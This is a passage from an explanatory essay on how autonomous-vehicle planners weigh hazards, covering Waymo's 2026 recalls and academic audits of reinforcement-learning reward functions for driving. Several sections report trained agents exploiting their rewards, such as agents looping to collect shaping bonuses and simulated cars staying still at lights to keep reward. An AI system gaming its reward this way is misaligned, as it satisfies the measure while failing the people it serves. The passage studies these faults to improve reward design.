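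The other conditions help explain why the fault stayed hidden. Where the map had a hard edge, the car would have kept away from the pole even if the pole had a low score. Where a bin stood beside the pole, the car would have avoided both by avoiding the bin. If 1 pole in 50 had a low score and 1 in 100 lacked a mapped edge, and the two were unrelated, only 1 pole in 5,000 would have had both problems, and few cars would ever have pulled over at one.

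Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and updated the map to put hard edges around them. Every affected car had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. Either update would probably have prevented the crash. With both, a car can still avoid a pole that the software gives a low score, as long as the map is right. None of the four later recalls involves a pole, which is some evidence that the updates worked.

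### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, stating in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that could be impassable.

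Slowing down helps with most hazards, because the energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed. A car that halves its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Slowing does much less in a flood, where the danger comes mainly from the depth and the current. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. For a watertight car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and has an underside of 8 square metres, that takes

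2.2 / 8 ≈ 0.28 metres of water above the underside

at any speed. A current can push the car off the road in shallower water, since the tyres lose grip as the car gets lighter. A planner that compromises between stopping and driving on may therefore get little benefit from the compromise.

Waymo doesn't explain why the fault affected higher-speed roads. Stopping there may carry a higher penalty because a following car might rear-end the robotaxi. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for driving into deep water, 1 point for stopping on a quiet street, and 20 for stopping on a fast road. The car should then stop if the chance of deep water is above 0.1% on the street or 2% on the fast road. If it estimates the chance at 1%, it stops on the street but keeps driving on the fast road.

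That would be the right decision if the costs were right. But if the true cost of driving into deep water is 10,000 points, the car should stop on the fast road whenever the chance of that is above 0.2%. The decision depends heavily on the cost of a rare event, which is hard to estimate.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change this decision. On the day of the incident, the company restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooded fast roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can keep its cars away from floods only as well as it can predict where roads will flood.

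### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025, Waymo extended its robotaxi service to freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. By April 2026, some of its cars were driving into construction zones. A closed freeway lane may look empty, but people can be working in it on foot. The table covers the incidents Waymo reported to NHTSA in 2026.

| Date | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
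| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix: cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the Bay Area: cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed freeway lanes | Changed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
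| 9 November | Three in lanes closed with cones | Suspended freeway service and filed another recall |

None of these incidents caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (spring incidents) and The Straits Times (autumn incidents).

Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger in the Bay Area, said that his car sped up even though there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He said the lanes were merging and it was hard to tell where one of them went (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Slade noticed the signs, but his account can't establish whether the car failed to recognise them or gave them too little weight.

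### Recognition or ranking

When Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, it only partly separated the two kinds of fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributed the Phoenix incidents to cars that did not recognise ramp closure signs. It attributed the Bay Area incidents to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Waymo didn't name the other hazards, which could include a queue of stopped cars or a vehicle merging into the robotaxi's lane.

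Both faults can produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose a planner multiplies the penalty for entering a closed lane by the probability it estimates that the lane is closed. Suppose also that staying in its present lane carries a penalty of 6 points because the car ahead is braking hard.

| Penalty for a closed lane | Estimated probability that it is closed | Cost of entering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
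| 20 | 90% | 18 | Stays out |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | Enters |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | Enters |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | Enters |

The second row is a ranking failure because the car estimates that the lane is almost certainly closed but treats this as less serious than the braking car. The third row is a recognition failure. In the last row, the car would still enter the lane if only the penalty or only the probability were corrected.

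A designer could make up for poor recognition by raising the penalty to 40 points. A 20% estimate would then give an expected penalty of 8 points, and the car would stay out of the closed lane. But it would also avoid an open lane whenever it put the chance of a closure above 15%, perhaps because of a stray cone on the hard shoulder. That can be dangerous too on a freeway, where the car may need the lane to avoid a braking vehicle.

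The June update was meant to improve recognition and give construction zones more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might already be in a construction zone. Slowing down limits the harm when the first two changes fail, because a car that slows from 110 to 50 km/h has about a fifth of the energy and much more time to react to a worker. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones and let remote staff help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

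Even a better ranking will sometimes be wrong. If a lorry swerves into the robotaxi's lane and the closed lane alongside is empty, the robotaxi should probably drive between the cones. Waymo hasn't said whether it used a larger penalty for closed lanes, which would still allow this escape, or a strict order of priorities, which would not.

### The return of the problem in the autumn

The second series of incidents had begun by 1 October. Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November, and three cars entered coned-off lanes three days later, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report.

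On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three robotaxis that had entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, apparently the incidents of 9 November, and another that had tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280. The police were running a traffic break, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the robotaxi briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it.

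Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and it was still developing the remedy when the filing became public. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) links to the new filing and quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but attributes the words to the DMV. If they are Waymo's description of the defect, the main problem in the autumn was recognition.

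The June change in priorities may therefore have worked whenever a car recognised a closure. A priority has no effect on a hazard that the car doesn't recognise, as happened in Austin when a remote agent reported that a school bus's signals were off. Of the 24 incidents from April to November, the seven on 18 May are the only ones for which Waymo is known to have named ranking as one possible cause. The freeway recalls are better evidence of poor recognition than of poor ranking.

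The incidents were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. The number of incidents may therefore overstate the number of separate faults, but people working in a closed lane could face the same mistake from several cars in one night.

### Repairing one situation at a time

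In June, before the autumn incidents, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had a wider problem. He listed three cases, involving floods, school buses and construction zones, in which the company carried on after a quick fix and then had more incidents. He wrote that restrictions on where cars may drive are hard to get right because a company may not be able to track every hazard in real time.

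Waymo's change on 6 November supports him on this point, since it was a restriction of this kind and failed within three days. The measures Waymo adopted in April had also relied partly on knowing about closures, and in May its cars drove into closures a different way, between cones rather than past ramp signs.

The June update is harder to judge because it changed the software itself. The published incidents in the second series start on 1 October, so they don't show whether incursions became rarer over the summer. Waymo also added freeway service in Austin in September. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, an outsider can't tell whether the update reduced the rate of incursions.

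Repairing priorities one pair at a time has a further difficulty. If a planner has to rank 20 kinds of hazard against each other, there are

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

and the right order within a pair may depend on the conditions. A school bus against a blocked priority vehicle is one pair, and a closed lane against a braking car is another. A repair to either pair leaves the other 189 as they were, and ordinary driving may not test most of them for months.

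Scoring every hazard on one scale of expected harm takes only 20 numbers, and correcting one number corrects several comparisons at once. But it also changes comparisons that were already right. If a designer raises the score for closed lanes to keep the car out of them, the car may stay out of one even when entering it would avoid a crash. An accurate scale is better than a list of corrected pairs, but a single wrong score can make a car drive into something it has detected, as happened with the pole in Phoenix.

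Before lifting the ban, California's DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, which requires more than a fix for one situation. Waymo could meet this condition with tests across many kinds of closure, including closures missing from its maps.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, it followed a crash on 8 May 2026:

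1. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it stopped.
2. Cross traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
3. The junction appeared clear, so the robotaxi moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's own report of the same crash, although the exact date is missing. It describes an 8 mph (13 km/h) collision in Austin that May. An officer had directed the other car into the junction. The robotaxi slowed to yield, but the cars still collided. Both needed towing, and Waymo reported no injuries.

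The car had recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it, so this was not simply a recognition failure. The software may have lost the instruction to stop, which stays in force until the officer cancels it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. Waymo's software may instead have kept the instruction but given it too little weight once the junction looked clear, which would be a ranking failure.

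Storing the officer's instruction for a fixed time would work poorly. A limit of 10 seconds is long enough if a passing bus hides the officer for 5 seconds, but too short if a lorry blocks the view for 30. If the car keeps the instruction indefinitely, it may stay stopped at the junction after the officer has reopened the road and left. A human driver would use other clues, such as whether cars beside them have started to move.

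Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It hasn't said publicly how long an updated car retains an instruction.

### Who or what set the priorities

Waymo did not give the cause of the defect in any of its filings on the pole, the flood and the June construction-zone recall. It also didn't disclose whether engineers chose the damage score and the priorities by hand or a neural network learned them. The perception system assigned the damage score, so a learned estimate is plausible. The word "prioritizing" could describe either method, as "reasoned" could in the school-bus recall. Press accounts of the two November filings don't settle the question either.

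Koopman asks whether the fixes are hard to get right because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. If so, these cases partly show a weakness in the alternative to written costs, because engineers can't correct a learned priority by editing one line. They have to retrain the network or add a written check on top of it, then test whether the new behaviour extends to other situations.

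The pole and flood incidents are therefore good evidence that a car can detect a hazard and still respond as if it were minor, but they only weakly support the claim that hand-tuned costs were responsible.

### Waymo's crash record

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars have 92% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to figures from the company's safety page that Engadget reported in June 2026. Rivers cites a newer figure from September 2026, 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles.

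The recalls are therefore not evidence that Waymo's cars weigh hazards worse than people do overall. The incidents are also rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. There were eleven incursions in that time, about one for every 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips don't use a freeway.

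But a crash record is a poor measure of the danger to road workers. The comparison leaves out all 24 of Waymo's incursions because none ended in a collision. That doesn't show the incursions were safe. If each had a 5% chance of a collision, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing none in 24. Judging the risk to a road crew would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each enter closed lanes per freeway mile, and the published accounts of the recalls give neither figure.

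## An audit of nineteen reward functions for driving

Uber, Cruise and Waymo never published the full cost functions of their planners, but academic researchers publish at least part of theirs. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving. They included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to study more closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully stated its reward function, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

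The audit consisted of eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| 2. Preference orderings | A drive that people agree is worse gets a higher score |
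| 3. Indifference points | The function accepts more risk of a crash than people would |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained cars misbehave in a way that the reward encourages |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well |
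| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task |

### Rewarding hints about good driving

A car that learns by trial and error may crash many times before it first reaches a destination, so it learns very little from a reward given only on arrival. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way as hints. But the car maximises the total reward, and it may gain more by collecting the smaller rewards than by driving well.

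Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable cases in two more. These judgements are partly subjective because the papers rarely say which terms are goals and which are hints. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of the eight separated its hints from its goals, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

It is easy to think of scenes in which the hints are wrong:

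- **Stay near the lane centre.** A car passing a cyclist should move away from the centre to leave more room. One team trained a car in a racing game and reported that it missed the best line through the track partly because it always tried to stay in the middle.
- **Don't change lanes.** If a pedestrian is stumbling along the edge of the road and the next lane is empty, the car should move over.
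- **Steer straight.** The paper that penalised steering had set its car the task of driving round a roundabout.

A hint's harm depends on its size. The roundabout car could receive up to 5 points per time step for speed, and a steering angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) reduced its reward by only 0.02 points, so the hint probably changed little. A lane-centre penalty in another paper was much stronger. Being one metre off the planned path reduced the reward as much as driving 10 km/h below the desired speed, and the drive ended as a failure if the car strayed more than 2 metres from the path. The first check detects both hints but doesn't distinguish the trivial one from the serious one.

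Genuine goals can also conflict. A fuel penalty, for example, discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues reply that if the weights are right, trading one genuine goal for another improves the drive overall. Giving up part of a goal to follow a hint doesn't improve the drive, because the hint has no value of its own.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to give hints without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving each state a potential Φ, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

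F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The car gains points when it moves to a better state and loses them again when it leaves.

Suppose γ is 1 and a car drives 2 metres from the lane centre for 3 seconds to get round a pothole. With an ordinary penalty of 1 point per second for each metre from the centre, the car loses 6 points. If the potential is minus the distance from the centre, the car loses 2 points on the way out and regains them on the way back, so the detour has no net penalty. The hint still guides a beginner towards the centre.

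The same cancellation happens over a whole drive. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every drive from that state gets the same total extra reward, so their ranking doesn't change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved a version of this for tasks that never end. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two sets of drives only if both have the same distribution of starting states. Ng and colleagues also showed that other forms of shaping can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

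Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens without the cancellation. Their agents had to cross small grids with a wall or a line of lava in the way. One bonus rewarded every step towards the goal but did not penalize steps away from it. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops collecting the bonus. With the same distances in the potential-based form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

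The guarantee covers the best policy but not the learner's safety during training. The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava. If it is negative everywhere else, stepping into the lava raises it and earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, that bonus was about 0.5 in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's setup, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole attempt the lava brings no advantage, but an untrained learner hasn't learned that. With a potential based on straight-line distance, 53% of attempts early in training ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Extra deaths are tolerable in a simulator but not when a car learns on a public road.

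Shaping may not speed up learning either. On the lava task, learning was no faster with the straight-line potential than with none, although it was faster with a potential based on the shortest open path. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but its terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which should reduce tuning.

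A more basic limit for driving is that potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking, including any mistakes. If the original reward scores a crash above staying parked, the shaped reward will too.

### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both scores for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. The table shows four of the seven.

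| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

The first function gives 1 point for every metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway through its drive, after 500 metres, has already earned 500 points. On Knox and colleagues' reading of its damage scale, total damage subtracts 0.00002 points, equal to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Nearly all the points the car loses by crashing are those it would have earned in the second half of the drive.

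This also means a completed drive always scores higher than a crash, so a car that can finish safely has no incentive to crash. The wrong ranking matters when the alternative to crashing is waiting. The roundabout function subtracts 1 point for each second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. If a fallen tree blocks the road with 40 seconds left before the time limit, a car that waits loses 40 points, but a car that drives into the tree loses only about 10.

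Knox and colleagues calculated these scores without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would often make the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its full penalty.

### How many crashes a function accepts

Real driving decisions involve a chance of crashing rather than a certainty. Suppose a completed drive earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. If the chance of a crash is p, the average score for driving is

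10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This equals zero, the score for staying parked, at the indifference point p = 10/110, or about 9%. The function scores driving above staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in eleven. To lower that tolerance to one drive in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 100 to 99,990.

The seven functions that failed the second check have no indifference point, because they score driving above staying parked even if a crash is certain. Knox and colleagues calculated the points for the other two.

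| Task | Crashes accepted | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | About 1 drive in 6 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | About 1 drive in 26 | 1.02 km |

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for human drivers in the United States, based on crashes reported to the police. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest crash rate, which they multiplied by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. Even under the stricter of the two functions, the acceptable crash rate per kilometre is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's. These ratios imply roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

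The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and 40 metres through a crowd is more dangerous than 40 metres of ordinary road. The result also depends on how long the parked car is penalised. The crowd function subtracts 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues counted 120 seconds of this. With a 60-second limit, the acceptable crash rate under this function would be only one drive in 81.

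The crowd function's crash penalty also rises with the square of the speed, and the audit assumed a collision at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second. For a collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the acceptable crash rate under the same formula is about one in 1,130 drives, or one every 45 km. The function therefore penalizes fast crashes much more heavily than the published figure suggests, but 45 km is still far below the 2,000 km between crashes for a drunk teenage driver.

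One defence of low crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes so often that it would learn never to move if the penalty were realistic. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves.

In the remaining checks, Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, perhaps because designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. The audit illustrates redundancy with a reward that counts damage to the car twice, once in a term for collisions and again in a term for repair costs.

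### Putting every outcome in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add outcomes without inventing weights. The score for a drive would be the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects.

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a trip is worth a total of $20 to everyone involved. Counting only deaths, the trip is worthwhile if the chance of killing someone is below 20 / 11,600,000, or one in 580,000. The designer doesn't have to guess a crash penalty, because the value of a statistical life comes from outside the training process.

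But money helps only once the designer has decided which outcomes to measure, and Knox and colleagues had trouble with all three they tried.

If a reward function measures progress as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Passengers would usually prefer the second taxi. The value of being dropped somewhere other than the destination also depends on why the passenger is travelling, since someone collecting urgent medicine loses more than someone buying a snack.

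**Obeying the law.** Penalties include fines, time in court and sometimes prison, which have no obvious common unit. Breaking the law also harms other people, and the collision term may already count some of that harm. The designer would also need the traffic laws and penalties of every region.

Late braking may frighten a passenger even when there is no danger. Surveys could measure passengers' experience, but self-reports are biased, and questions after every trip would be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again.

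### Attempts to make the checks easier

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same faults in a partly overlapping set of papers. Nine of the papers left out comfort, and none adapted its reward to the driving context. Two penalised hard braking, a penalty that can conflict with safety, as Uber's limits on emergency braking did in Tempe.

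Abouelazm and colleagues found the eight checks "non-trivial" to apply. Looking for loopholes, for example, requires working out what a reward encourages across a huge range of traffic situations, which they considered impractical by hand. They called for an automatic framework and suggested starting with software that generates dangerous scenarios. The preference check is much easier because it takes only a few lines of arithmetic once somebody has chosen the drives.

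Knox and colleagues propose combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, based on a measure such as time to collision. This reward would probably fail the first check. A short time to collision indicates a risk of harm but is not itself harm, so penalizing it is reward shaping by their standard.

Muslimani and colleagues, including Knox, turned the second check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some outcomes, and software counts the pairs that the reward function ranks the same way. Without ties, the score is

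(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

In the driving example, a successful drive earns 10 points, parking earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A fourth option has a 10% chance of a crash and otherwise succeeds, so it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward function ranks this gamble above parking, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

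That score looks fairly good, but the one disagreement is about whether the car should take a 10% risk of crashing. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a trivial one. It also can't reveal faults that appear only in drives left out of the ranking.

The score helped people choose between reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for a simple grid world with food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the scores. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Landers trained with the resulting rewards reached the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20%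 otherwise. These two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent the faults rather than detect them afterwards. The designer lists objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which replaces a hint with the goal it serves. The designer then chooses measurable outcomes and sets their weights by asking people to compare imaginary drives. Shi and Knox give no experimental results.

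One of their examples shows how hard it is to choose what to measure. They suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collisions. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian, and the impact lasts a tenth of a second. The car slows by about 0.5 metres per second, a deceleration of roughly 5 m/s², whereas braking hard enough to avoid the pedestrian could take 8 m/s². Hitting the pedestrian would therefore score better than braking if peak acceleration were the only measure.

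Researchers still use some of the rewards that the audit criticised. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for smooth steering and aligned heading, and a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car can keep collecting that bonus until the drive ends. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and notes that the rewards it generated with language models are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre at every time step.

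## Many-term rewards and tuned planners against simple rewards

The driving teams in Knox and colleagues' audit designed their rewards by trial and error. A reward tuned this way suits the learning algorithm the designer used but may not suit another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often this happens.

The experiments used a small simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest version gives 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.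 Other versions add hints, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

### Overfitting a reward

A reward function is overfit if it works better than an alternative with one learning algorithm and its settings, but worse than that alternative over a wider range of algorithms and settings. If M is the true measure of success, D₁ the setup the designer used and D the wider range, then reward r₁ is overfit when some other reward r₂ gives

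E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. Then they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical. One function produced about 13,000 steps without hunger at 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8, out of a possible 400,000. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a set of 107 functions.

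The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these, 97% added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the simplest one. Sixteen people submitted a reward whose best policy missed the goal in some layouts of the grid.

One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is never to eat, even though each number looks sensible. An agent that goes to eat earns 2.7 points on the way to the food, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That is about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step. Most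 participants, like this one, judged how good each situation was in isolation, and few considered how the points would add up.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit it. To test this, the researchers retrained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted the final reward as overfit if a reward the participant had discarded beat it by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes with any of the three.

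That threshold is only 4 extra steps per 200-step episode, and each participant had several discarded rewards that could pass it, so 68% may be too high. Some cases are much clearer. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

The simplest reward was the best of the 107 for two of the four algorithms tested. But this is a toy problem in which an agent can find the food by chance, and a car is much less likely to reach its destination that way.

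### A driving reward that failed with larger batches

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for driving in the CARLA simulator. They started from Roach, a popular planner trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate all three desired values.

These rules had side effects. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there collects the full speed reward at no risk. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again. Roach also ended a training drive if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane a route-finding program had picked. The car therefore had to change lanes where the program had chosen, regardless of traffic. It sometimes stopped on a highway to wait for a gap or changed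 lanes into another vehicle.

The replacement reward, CaRL, is based on progress along the route:

reward per step = (percentage of route completed in that step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it doesn't. On a 1-kilometre route, a metre of progress earns 0.1 points, or 0.05 if the car is 4 km/h over the speed limit. A serious violation such as a collision ends the drive, so the car can't earn any more points. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and for running red lights.

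Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with both rewards and two batch sizes. A batch is the amount of experience the algorithm averages over before it updates the network, and large batches make it practical to collect experience on many simulators at once. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
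|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The Roach reward is overfit to the small batch by Booth and colleagues' definition. It scores 13 points higher than CaRL with that batch, but averages 18 points across both batch sizes, compared with CaRL's 29.5. With the large batch, the Roach-trained cars stood still on many routes, which earned them high rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise get a car out of this behavior.

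Too few updates may also explain the result. Both runs used the same amount of experience, so the network received a quarter as many updates with batches four times as large. By the end of training, the Roach cars had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, and more training might have helped. However, the CaRL cars learned to drive with no more updates than the Roach cars.

If each reward gets the batch size that suits it, CaRL leads by only 38 to 34. Its larger advantage came from scale, with the CaRL planner reaching 64 after training with 30 times as much experience, a batch size of 16,384 and a wider view of the road. Roach scores 22 in the paper's final comparison, but with its original settings and a thirtieth of the experience, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

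A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still did better than CaRL, with 73 points and half as many collisions with vehicles. It had an unfair advantage because it knew in advance which kind of hazard was coming and had special rules for some kinds of hazard.

### What the simple reward leaves to the designer

CaRL's formula fits on one line, but its appendix lists eleven hand-written rules for violations, of which six end the drive and five reduce the reward. A car loses half its reward if a one-second forecast predicts a collision, and in CARLA this reduction lasts for the next 500 simulation steps. A car on a lane marking gets no reward. The distance from the lane centre is the same kind of hint that Knox and colleagues criticised. Jaeger and colleagues kept it because the cars ignored lanes without it.

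The limits also differed between the two simulators. In CARLA, the reward treats braking as uncomfortable above 20 m/s², more than twice what a car can reach on a dry road, so the limit should almost never matter. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real drives, the limit is about 4 m/s², which any emergency stop would exceed. Jaeger and colleagues took the nuPlan value from human driving and set the CARLA limit loosely because they had no human data for its simulated vehicles.

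CaRL also fails the check that most of the audited rewards failed. In CARLA, a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. The designers kept the crash penalty small so that an untrained car would not learn to stay parked.

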